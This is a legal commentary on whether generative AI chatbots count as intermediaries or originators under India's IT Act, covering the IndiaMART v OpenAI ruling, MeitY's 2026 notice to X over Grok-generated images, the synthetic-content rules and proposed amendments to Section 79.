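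SCC Online's *Is ChatGPT an Intermediary or an Originator Under India's IT Act?* summarises the decision that Justice Ravi Krishan Kapur gave on 20 May 2026, after hearing both sides. IndiaMART argued that ChatGPT was an intermediary and functioned as a search engine. The comparison was sensible because Section 2(1)(w) lists search engines as intermediaries. If ChatGPT was an intermediary, Rule 3(1)(n) required it to respect citizens' constitutional rights, including those in Articles 14, 19 and 21. IndiaMART said the rule prohibited selective discrimination. It also alleged disparagement, trade mark dilution and unfair trade practice, and claimed that users had a right to know IndiaMART existed.

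OpenAI replied that it was not an intermediary and so had no obligation under Rule 3(1)(n). It denied that ChatGPT was a search engine and described ChatGPT's response as that of an "originator" under Section 2(1)(za). It also denied any violation of trade mark or copyright law. SCC Online presents this passage as the court's holding, but it comes from paragraph 10 of the judgment, which records OpenAI's submissions. The judge's own view was more cautious.

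The judge found prima facie that ChatGPT's generative qualities make it an originator rather than an intermediary. But he called the classification "complicated and vexed" and a question of both law and fact. He left it to be decided at the final hearing, after technical, scientific and expert evidence. He noted that Parliament passed the IT Act long before generative AI, when only humans or legal entities could originate messages. He called for such questions to be addressed through legislation, "not only through Government Advisories".

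The age of the Act is perhaps less of an obstacle than the judge suggested. An originator must be a person, and ChatGPT is not one. But the definition includes anyone who "causes" a message to be generated, which covers OpenAI, a legal person. Section 11 of the Act also attributes a record to the originator if the originator's automated system sent it. However, a user who types a prompt also causes a message to be generated. And since an intermediary cannot be an originator, a court must decide whether OpenAI is an intermediary for the answer before it can call OpenAI the originator.

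The judge dismissed IndiaMART's application mostly for reasons that had little to do with the IT Act. He held that no law obliges a private business to promote another company's economic interests, and that OpenAI could leave IndiaMART out because no contract, statute or constitutional duty required its inclusion. He found no falsity, deception or confusion, and said that silence alone gives no cause of action. He also said that granting the orders would invite a flood of litigation and disrupt ChatGPT.

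The finding that OpenAI was an originator rather than an intermediary helped the company, although commentators usually treat the loss of intermediary status as bad for AI companies. IndiaMART wanted ChatGPT to be classed as an intermediary so that OpenAI would owe the duty under Rule 3(1)(n), which does not apply to originators. OpenAI did not need Section 79 because nobody was suing it over unlawful words that it might have blamed on a third party. In a defamation case, OpenAI would want to be an intermediary, and the claimant would quote its Calcutta pleadings against it.

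The ruling has limited value as precedent because it is an interim decision by one judge and does not bind courts in other states. The judge would also probably have reached the same result if he had assumed that ChatGPT was an intermediary. Still, an Indian court heard both sides and took the view that generating text weighs against intermediary status.

### What the government has said since

Officials began to discuss chatbots' legal status openly in March 2025, when X users were asking Grok, the chatbot built into X, about Indian politicians and publicising its replies. The Week's *X responsible for Grok generated content Govt source*, a news agency report of 20 March, quotes an unnamed official who was asked whether X could be held responsible for Grok's output. "Prima facie, it seems Yes", the official replied, but added that this was a personal view that needed legal scrutiny. MeitY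 was in talks with X, and the official expected a firm legal view soon. The official did not say whether X would be responsible because it was not an intermediary or because it had neglected its duties as one.

A drafting committee that MeitY appointed in July 2025 addressed the question more fully that November in the *India AI Governance Guidelines*. It wrote that the definition of an intermediary needs clarifying for systems that generate data from prompts "or even autonomously". After paraphrasing the conditions in section 79(2)(b), it said that the immunity appears not to cover "many types of AI systems that generate or modify content".

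This was the closest a government document had come to stating that AI output falls outside Section 79. The committee left open whether an AI company meets the definition of an intermediary and relied on the conditions for immunity. On that reasoning, a company could be an intermediary and still have no immunity for text that its model selected. The committee also hedged, using the words "appears" and "many types". It recommended amending the IT Act to clarify AI systems' classification, obligations and liability, but saw no need for a separate AI statute. The guidelines are advisory and do not change the Act.

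In July 2026 Manish Tewari, an opposition member of the Lok Sabha, Parliament's lower house, asked whether generative AI tools and chatbots are intermediaries, and whether the government would write separate rules for platforms that host other people's data and platforms that create original material. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, singled out the question as particularly important. In a written reply on 29 July, quoted by Outlook India, Jitin Prasada, the minister of state for electronics and information technology, said that both intermediary status and immunity depend on "the nature of the service provided, the functions performed" and the applicable law. Prasada described the IT Act as technology-neutral and said that any new law would follow the usual legislative process.

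The reply partly avoids the question because it does not classify any actual product. But it is a correct reading of the Act, and more accurate than a blanket yes or no.

### Applying the functional test

The company behind a stand-alone chatbot such as ChatGPT is probably an intermediary for the documents and past prompts it stores for users, because in storing them it acts much like a web host. It is probably not an intermediary for the chatbot's answer to an open question, for the reasons that apply to Gemini. Editing and translation fall in between. If a user uploads a defamatory article and the chatbot translates it faithfully, the accusation is the user's, but the company would still have to argue that translation does not "modify" the information under limb (b). If the translation adds a new accusation, the company cannot make that argument for the addition.

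A chatbot that quotes search results combines its own text with other people's. Suppose it links to a newspaper article that accuses a politician of corruption, quotes one sentence accurately and adds a summary. The link and the quotation are the newspaper's information, so for those the company can compare itself to a search engine. The chatbot selected them, but search engines also select and rank results, and Parliament would hardly have listed search engines as intermediaries if it thought that ranking always forfeits protection. The summary is the chatbot's own, including any error it introduces, such as changing "accused of corruption" to "convicted of corruption". *IndiaMART* suggests that a court may be unwilling to divide an answer this way, since the judge treated ChatGPT as an originator even though the complaint was about links.

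A chatbot replying inside a social network involves at least three parties. A user asks the question in public, the developer's model writes the reply, and the network publishes it. DSK Legal's *From Neutral Conduits to Content Architects* distinguishes a platform that hosts an AI tool developed and operated by a third party from one that integrates its own. A network that hosts another company's chatbot may remain an intermediary, because it stores and transmits the replies on that company's behalf, as it does for any other account. The developer would have a weaker claim to immunity than the network. When the network runs the chatbot itself, the user who asked the question is the only third party to whom it could attribute the reply.

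This makes corporate structure important. If a network and an AI developer have the same owner but are separate companies, each is legally "another person", and the network could claim that it only hosts the developer's posts. A court might not accept this if the network had built the chatbot into its service and promoted it. Pahwa's argument about private conversations also doesn't apply, because the reply is public from the start. If another user then posts a screenshot of the reply, the network is an ordinary intermediary for the screenshot, and could be immune for that copy but liable for the original.

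The network's recommendation system may also put its immunity at risk. Telangana Today reported in 2026 that the government was examining whether Meta still qualifies as an intermediary, given that its systems decide "what is shown to whom" and promote content for payment. The report relied on unnamed sources, not a formal decision. If a court ruled that these practices disqualify a network, the network could lose protection for a chatbot's reply even when an unrelated company runs the chatbot. The same reasoning would apply to ordinary users' posts.

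## How immunity is withdrawn through notices, rules and amendment

Indian courts have barely begun to consider the status argument. The due-diligence argument is easier for the government to use, because MeitY writes the duties itself and can accuse a company of breaching them without going to court. In January 2026 it accused X of such a breach over sexualised images that users were making with Grok.

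### The notice to X over Grok

Supreme Court Observer's *Controversy over Grok's images* describes X as flooded with explicit images made without the consent of the people in them. According to LiveLaw's *Union Govt Writes To X Corp Over Alleged Misuse Of 'Grok' AI* (2026), MeitY sent X a notice on 2 January saying that people were using Grok to make obscene images of women and share them from fake accounts, and that some were altering photographs women had posted of themselves. The ministry called this a "serious failure of platform-level safeguards". Four days earlier, according to JurisHour, it had issued an advisory telling all intermediaries to review how they moderated content.

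The notice bound only X, which MeitY addressed as a significant social media intermediary, the Rules' category for the largest social networks. X had to remove the unlawful images, act against the accounts responsible, and review how Grok processed prompts and images and what its safety guardrails allowed. It had 72 hours to report back. Rediff's *Govt Orders X Review of Grok Over Explicit Content* (2026) quotes MeitY's warning that the consequences of non-compliance would include "the loss of the exemption from liability under Section 79". The ministry also listed offences for which it said X could face prosecution, and cited Section 85 of the IT Act, which covers offences by companies.

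The demand for a review of Grok's design went further than an ordinary takedown request, though it has some basis in the words "by itself" in Rule 3(1)(b). According to Supreme Court Observer, the Internet Freedom Foundation objected that neither the Act nor the Rules empower MeitY to issue general compliance directions. That objection is stronger against the design review than against the removal of specific images, because Section 79(3)(b) expressly lets the government notify an intermediary of unlawful material.

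MeitY extended X's deadline to 5 pm on 7 January, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Extends Deadline for X to Submit Report on Grok AI Content*. X replied that it was complying with Indian law and had taken down and blocked content. "They have not given us specifics," an official told The Hindu (2026). The ministry called the reply inadequate and asked X to explain how it would prevent such images, with details of Grok's architecture, data inputs and filters. X had admitted a lapse by 12 January, according to Financial Express' *X admits lapse* (2026).

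Elon Musk, who controls X, said that users who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as those who uploaded it. A post circulating on X compared Grok to a pen, which does not decide what gets written. The comparison fits better here than it would for Gemini's answer about Modi, because a user who wanted a woman's photograph altered supplied the photograph and described the change. But Grok's developer, unlike a pen maker, can restrict the images it produces. Holding users responsible also does not settle whether X is immune, because Section 79 is meant for content that others are responsible for and still requires the intermediary to meet its own duties.

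Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, but India did not. Supreme Court Observer reports that X kept its immunity, and no court is known to have held that X lost it over Grok's images.

MeitY could not have removed the immunity by letter in any case. Section 79 is a defence, so a judge would decide whether X could rely on it, and only after someone had sued or prosecuted X over particular images. Ministers tend to describe the loss as automatic. L. Murugan, the junior information minister, said in a written reply on 5 August, reported in ProKerala's *Govt to ensure internet remains free from obscene content, deepfakes* (2026), that intermediaries lose their exemption if they fail to observe the Rules. Rule 7 says something close to that, but a court would still have to find a breach.

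Government lawyers have argued for such a finding in a Delhi High Court case about posts by the journalist Rana Ayyub. According to ThePrint, they said X's protection was "liable to be withdrawn". X answered that the IT Act treats originators and intermediaries as mutually exclusive, and that any removal order should therefore go to Ayyub as the originator. This argument is sensible for a journalist's posts, but it could hurt X if a court has to decide who originated Grok's images.

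### The February 2026 amendment

MeitY notified an amendment to the IT Rules on 10 February 2026, and it took effect ten days later. The amendment covers the kind of image that prompted the Grok notice, but it did not begin as a response to Grok, because the ministry had published a draft in October 2025, before the notice.

The amendment regulates "synthetically generated information". Vikaspedia's *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules*, a page on a government information portal, reproduces the definition. It covers audio, visual or audio-visual information that someone has used a computer to create or alter so that it appears real, and that depicts a person or event in a way people are likely to take for a real person or event. A convincing fake photograph of a minister accepting a bribe meets this definition, but an obvious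 cartoon of the same scene probably does not. The Rules exclude some good-faith uses. According to Mondaq's *Decoding the Information Technology Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code Amendment*, one exclusion covers tools used solely to translate content or improve its clarity or accessibility, provided they do not change any material part of it.

Rule 3(3) contains the main new duties, which apply to an intermediary that "offers its computer resource" for making or spreading synthetic content. Mondaq's *Update Overview of the IT Intermediary Amendment Rules 2026* gives image generators and voice-cloning tools as examples. The intermediary must use technical measures to prevent unlawful synthetic content. It must label lawful synthetic content and attach metadata or an identifier so that people can trace its origin. It must also warn users about misuse.

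The largest social networks have further duties under Rule 4(1A). Before publishing a post, they must ask the user whether it is synthetic, use reasonable technical measures to check the answer, and label the post prominently if it is. This makes them partly responsible for detecting synthetic material made with another company's tool.

The amendment also shortened several time limits for intermediaries generally. I4C's *IT Act & Rules*, which carries a copy of MeitY's published answers to frequently asked questions (FAQs), sets out the changes:

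| What the intermediary receives | Old limit | New limit |
|---|---|---|
| A court or government order to remove material | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| A complaint about nudity, sexual acts, impersonation or morphed images | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Certain other requests to remove content under Rule 3(1)(b) | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| Any other user grievance | 15 days | 7 days |

The three-hour limit runs from when the intermediary receives the order, not from when the deepfake appears. But a platform that doubts whether an order is lawful now has very little time to check. SFLC.in's *SFLC Initial Comments on 2026 SGI Rules* argues that the shorter limits leave no time for human review and will lead platforms to remove too much. This seems likely, because a platform keeps its immunity if it removes a lawful post in compliance with the Rules, but may lose it if it leaves an unlawful post up too long.

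A platform that breaches these duties may lose its immunity, but what counts as a breach is disputed. Under the October 2025 draft, a large network would fail in its due diligence if it "knowingly permits, promotes or fails to act upon" synthetic content that broke the Rules. SFLC.in says MeitY kept this "deemed failure" standard in the final amendment, and objects that a platform could lose safe harbour merely for being aware of such content. Governance Now's *Safe harbour under siege after AI content rules* criticised the draft for changing the Supreme Court's actual knowledge test from *Shreya Singhal*.

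MeitY can reasonably answer that *Shreya Singhal* interpreted Section 79(3)(b), which concerns failure to remove unlawful material, whereas due diligence comes under Section 79(2)(c). But this distinction would do little to help a platform if it could still lose its immunity because of knowledge gained from its own detection software. The platform would then have to judge for itself which posts are unlawful, a task the Supreme Court wanted to spare intermediaries.

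### What the amendment leaves out

The dispute between the government and Google began with written answers. The definition of synthetically generated information appears to exclude these because it refers only to audio, visual and audio-visual information. MeitY's FAQs say that text-only AI output falls outside the definition, while JSA writes slightly more cautiously that it "may not" be covered. Mondaq points out that the amendment itself does not explicitly exclude text-only output. The FAQs are not a legal document and cannot change the Rules, so the definition would matter more in court.

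If Gemini wrote its answer about Modi as text, the answer would fall outside the definition, but if it read the same words aloud in a cloned human voice, the recording might fall inside, and the company would have to label it. This distinction makes sense for regulating impersonation, but it has little to do with whether an answer is defamatory or biased.

Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI generated content* notes that AI text remains subject to the older duties. The due-diligence argument for a chatbot's written answer therefore still depends on Rule 3(1)(b), with the same difficulties that Chandrasekhar had in 2023 and 2024.

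The amendment also binds only intermediaries. SFLC.in objects that the amendment implicitly treats AI generation tools as intermediaries, blurring the line between an intermediary and a company that sells software as a service. The objection is sound, because MeitY cannot widen the Act's definition of an intermediary through rules made under it. If a court adopted the provisional view in *IndiaMART* that ChatGPT is an originator, and applied the same reasoning to image generators, the company behind a generator would escape Rule 3(3) for its output. A social network hosting the images would still have to label them, but would have to detect them without the metadata that the generator was supposed to add.

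The government therefore has a practical reason not to press the status argument too hard, because it can require an AI company to label its output under the IT Rules only if the company is an intermediary. According to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026), the government told Parliament in a July 2026 reply that a chatbot's status depends on its functions and that intermediaries lose their exemption if they breach the new duties.

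Even if a company accepted all the duties of an intermediary, a court could find that it never had immunity. The provider of an image generator could satisfy the due-diligence condition in limb (c) of Section 79(2) by labelling every picture, embedding the metadata and blocking unlawful requests. It would still have to show under limb (b) that it did not select or modify the information. The amendment confirms that removing content under the Rules does not breach limb (b), but it is not known to give the same assurance about generating content.

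### Draft Rule 3(4) and the force of advisories

ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* (2026) explains that platforms could contest MeitY's earlier directions or delay complying because no rule tied compliance to safe harbour. On 30 March 2026, MeitY published a draft amendment that would add such a rule.

According to SFLC.in's *Initial Statement* on the draft, the new Rule 3(4) would require intermediaries to comply with any clarification, advisory, order, direction, standard operating procedure, code of practice or guideline that MeitY issues about their duties. Compliance would form part of due diligence under Section 79, so a company that ignored an advisory could lose its immunity. As safeguards, MeitY would have to issue each instrument in writing, state its legal basis, say whom it covers and what they must do, and keep it consistent with the Act and the Rules.

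MeitY says in *Inviting feedback comments of stakeholders* (2026) that the draft would strengthen compliance with its advisories and directions. S. Krishnan, the ministry's most senior civil servant, told reporters on 7 April that the changes were "simply clarifying in nature" and that the ministry would not exceed its authority, according to CIO Insider's *IT Rules Tweaks don't Expand Powers, May Ease Norms* (2026). The case for clarity is fair, because companies now have to guess whether an advisory restates a binding duty or only expresses a preference, and the March 2024 letters mixed the two.

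The draft rule is harder to accept as only a clarification, because it attaches the loss of immunity to documents that previously had no such consequence. The Internet Freedom Foundation said the draft would give MeitY "uncanalised power", meaning power without adequate limits, and that the instruments it lists have no basis in the Act's rule-making provisions (quoted in ThePrint). The Global Network Initiative warned in its *GNI Statement on India's Draft IT Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics* that measures in the draft could undermine trust in digital services unless they came with legal safeguards and transparency requirements. SFLC.in went further and asked MeitY to withdraw the whole draft (CIO&Leader, *SFLC.in Urges MeitY to Withdraw Draft IT Rules Amendments*).

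The legal objection is that advisories bypass Parliament. Section 79(2)(c) makes immunity depend on guidelines that the central government "prescribes", which under the Act means issuing them through rules. The government must lay rules before Parliament for thirty days while it is in session. MeitY does not have to do this with an advisory, and SFLC.in notes that the government never published its directions to install the Sanchar Saathi app on all devices. CCG, a technology-law research centre in Delhi, argues that Rule 3(4) would be *ultra vires*, or beyond the ministry's legal powers, because it exceeds the rule-making power in Section 87 and gives advisories the effect of rules without putting them before Parliament.

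Draft Rule 3(4) would go before Parliament like any other rule, but Parliament would be examining a general power to issue advisories without knowing what future advisories might contain. Requiring advisories to be consistent with the Act and Rules does not fix the draft either. If advisories can only repeat existing duties, Rule 3(4) adds very little, because a company that breaches those duties already risks its immunity. If they can add new duties, MeitY would be changing the conditions of a statutory immunity by letter.

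SFLC.in says an advisory like those on AI models would become binding if MeitY issued it after Rule 3(4) came into force. If MeitY then reissued the permission requirement of 1 March 2024, a start-up could still challenge it as beyond MeitY's powers, and would probably be right. But the start-up would have to release its model without permission and risk losing its immunity if a court disagreed. Many companies would apply for permission instead, even if the requirement was unlawful.

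The ministry could also use the power to protect users. *Tell users about takedown notices* (Hindustan Times, 2 December 2026) reported an advisory asking platforms to show affected users the government's takedown notices, along with the action taken and the alleged violation. The advisory does not cover blocking orders under Section 69A. Users would benefit if platforms had to follow it, but MeitY could achieve the same result with an ordinary rule.

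In August an official said that MeitY might notify Rule 3(4) separately from the rest of the draft, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026). As of early December 2026, MeitY is not known to have done so. Until it does, a platform that ignores an advisory loses its immunity only if it also breaches the Act or the existing Rules.

### Proposals to amend the Act

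Parliament could avoid these problems by amending Section 79. In July 2026 the government was reviewing whether AI companies should have the same immunity as social networks, as part of its work on a proposed AI law. Outlook Business, citing Business Standard and The Indian Express, reported that officials were looking for gaps in the IT Act and the existing AI guidelines. They were considering synthetic media, data ownership, AI agents that act with little human supervision, and the liability of companies that develop advanced models. Manish Mohta, founder of an AI company, told Outlook Business that developers, businesses using their models and end users should share liability proportionately. Section 79 cannot apportion liability because it determines only whether an intermediary is immune.

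In early August the government was in talks with Meta over its recommendation systems and paid posts (Singh, *Govt vs Meta*, 2026). Later that month it told Meta that safe harbour would not cover violations involving child sexual abuse material (The New Indian Express, *'Safe harbour won't cover CSAM violations'*, 2026). By mid-September it was questioning Meta's intermediary status over advertisements on Facebook and Instagram (Hindustan Times, *Centre questions Meta's 'intermediary' status over Facebook, Instagram ads*, 2026).

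Advertising is probably the government's best ground against Meta. Under limb (b), an intermediary must not select who receives a transmission, and Meta's system does more of that selecting when an advertiser pays to reach likely buyers than it does for an ordinary post. Meta could answer that the advertiser sets the criteria and its software only applies them. Losing immunity for paid advertisements would not mean losing it for ordinary posts, because the Act applies to each record separately.

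The Supreme Court has also begun to question Section 79. In *Just Rights For Children Alliance vs S. Harish* (2026), an order of 15 October about child sexual abuse material, the judges repeated their 2024 ruling that an intermediary cannot claim immunity unless it conducts due diligence and reports such material to the police. In a part of the order on persistent failures by intermediaries, they considered the "need to rethink and move beyond Section 79" and discussed exemplary fines. The government could adjust fines to the seriousness of a breach, which it cannot do with the threat of removing immunity.

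In early November, Business Standard's *Govt weighs removing 'blanket protection' for social media platforms* (2026) reported that the government was considering the most ambitious proposal so far, which would end blanket protection for social networks whose algorithms rank, promote or suppress users' posts. A senior official said such a network was "no longer just a pipeline" and had an active role in what happened to the content. Only services that carry messages between users without interfering would keep the protection. The discussions were preliminary, and the official expected consultations to take some time.

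The official's comparison with a pipeline is partly persuasive, but the proposal is very broad because almost every large social network ranks posts. A network that ranks posts by date would presumably face less legal risk than one that tries to put the most useful first, even if both carried the same unlawful post. A narrower amendment could remove immunity only for posts that a network had actively promoted.

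The officials also accepted that the change would require amending the IT Act. Free Press Journal's *Clash With Big Tech* notes that an amendment would need Parliament's approval. The need for an amendment weakens the argument that Meta has already lost its status by ranking posts. If ranking disqualified a network under the present Act, the government would not have to amend the Act to end the network's protection.

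Officials were also considering a way for users to ask platforms directly to remove deepfakes and intimate images of themselves. One official told Business Standard that most such removals currently require a police complaint or a court order. That seems to conflict with the February amendment, which already lets users complain directly to platforms about nudity, impersonation or morphed images and gives platforms two hours to act. The government may want a stronger mechanism or better enforcement.

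SFLC.in (2026) responded to the proposal in a statement on 6 November, noting that the discussions also covered greater oversight of social networks and advance notice of product changes. Advance notice would be a milder form of the permission requirement that MeitY dropped in March 2024, since companies would not have to wait for approval, but a ministry that learns of a launch in advance can still press a company to delay it.

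The November proposal would do little to settle whether chatbots have immunity. It could affect Grok's public replies on X, because X's algorithms rank them along with other posts. No social network ranks a private answer from ChatGPT or Gemini, and an amendment about ranking users' posts would leave open whether that answer is third-party information. The proposed AI law could address that question, but the government has not published a bill.
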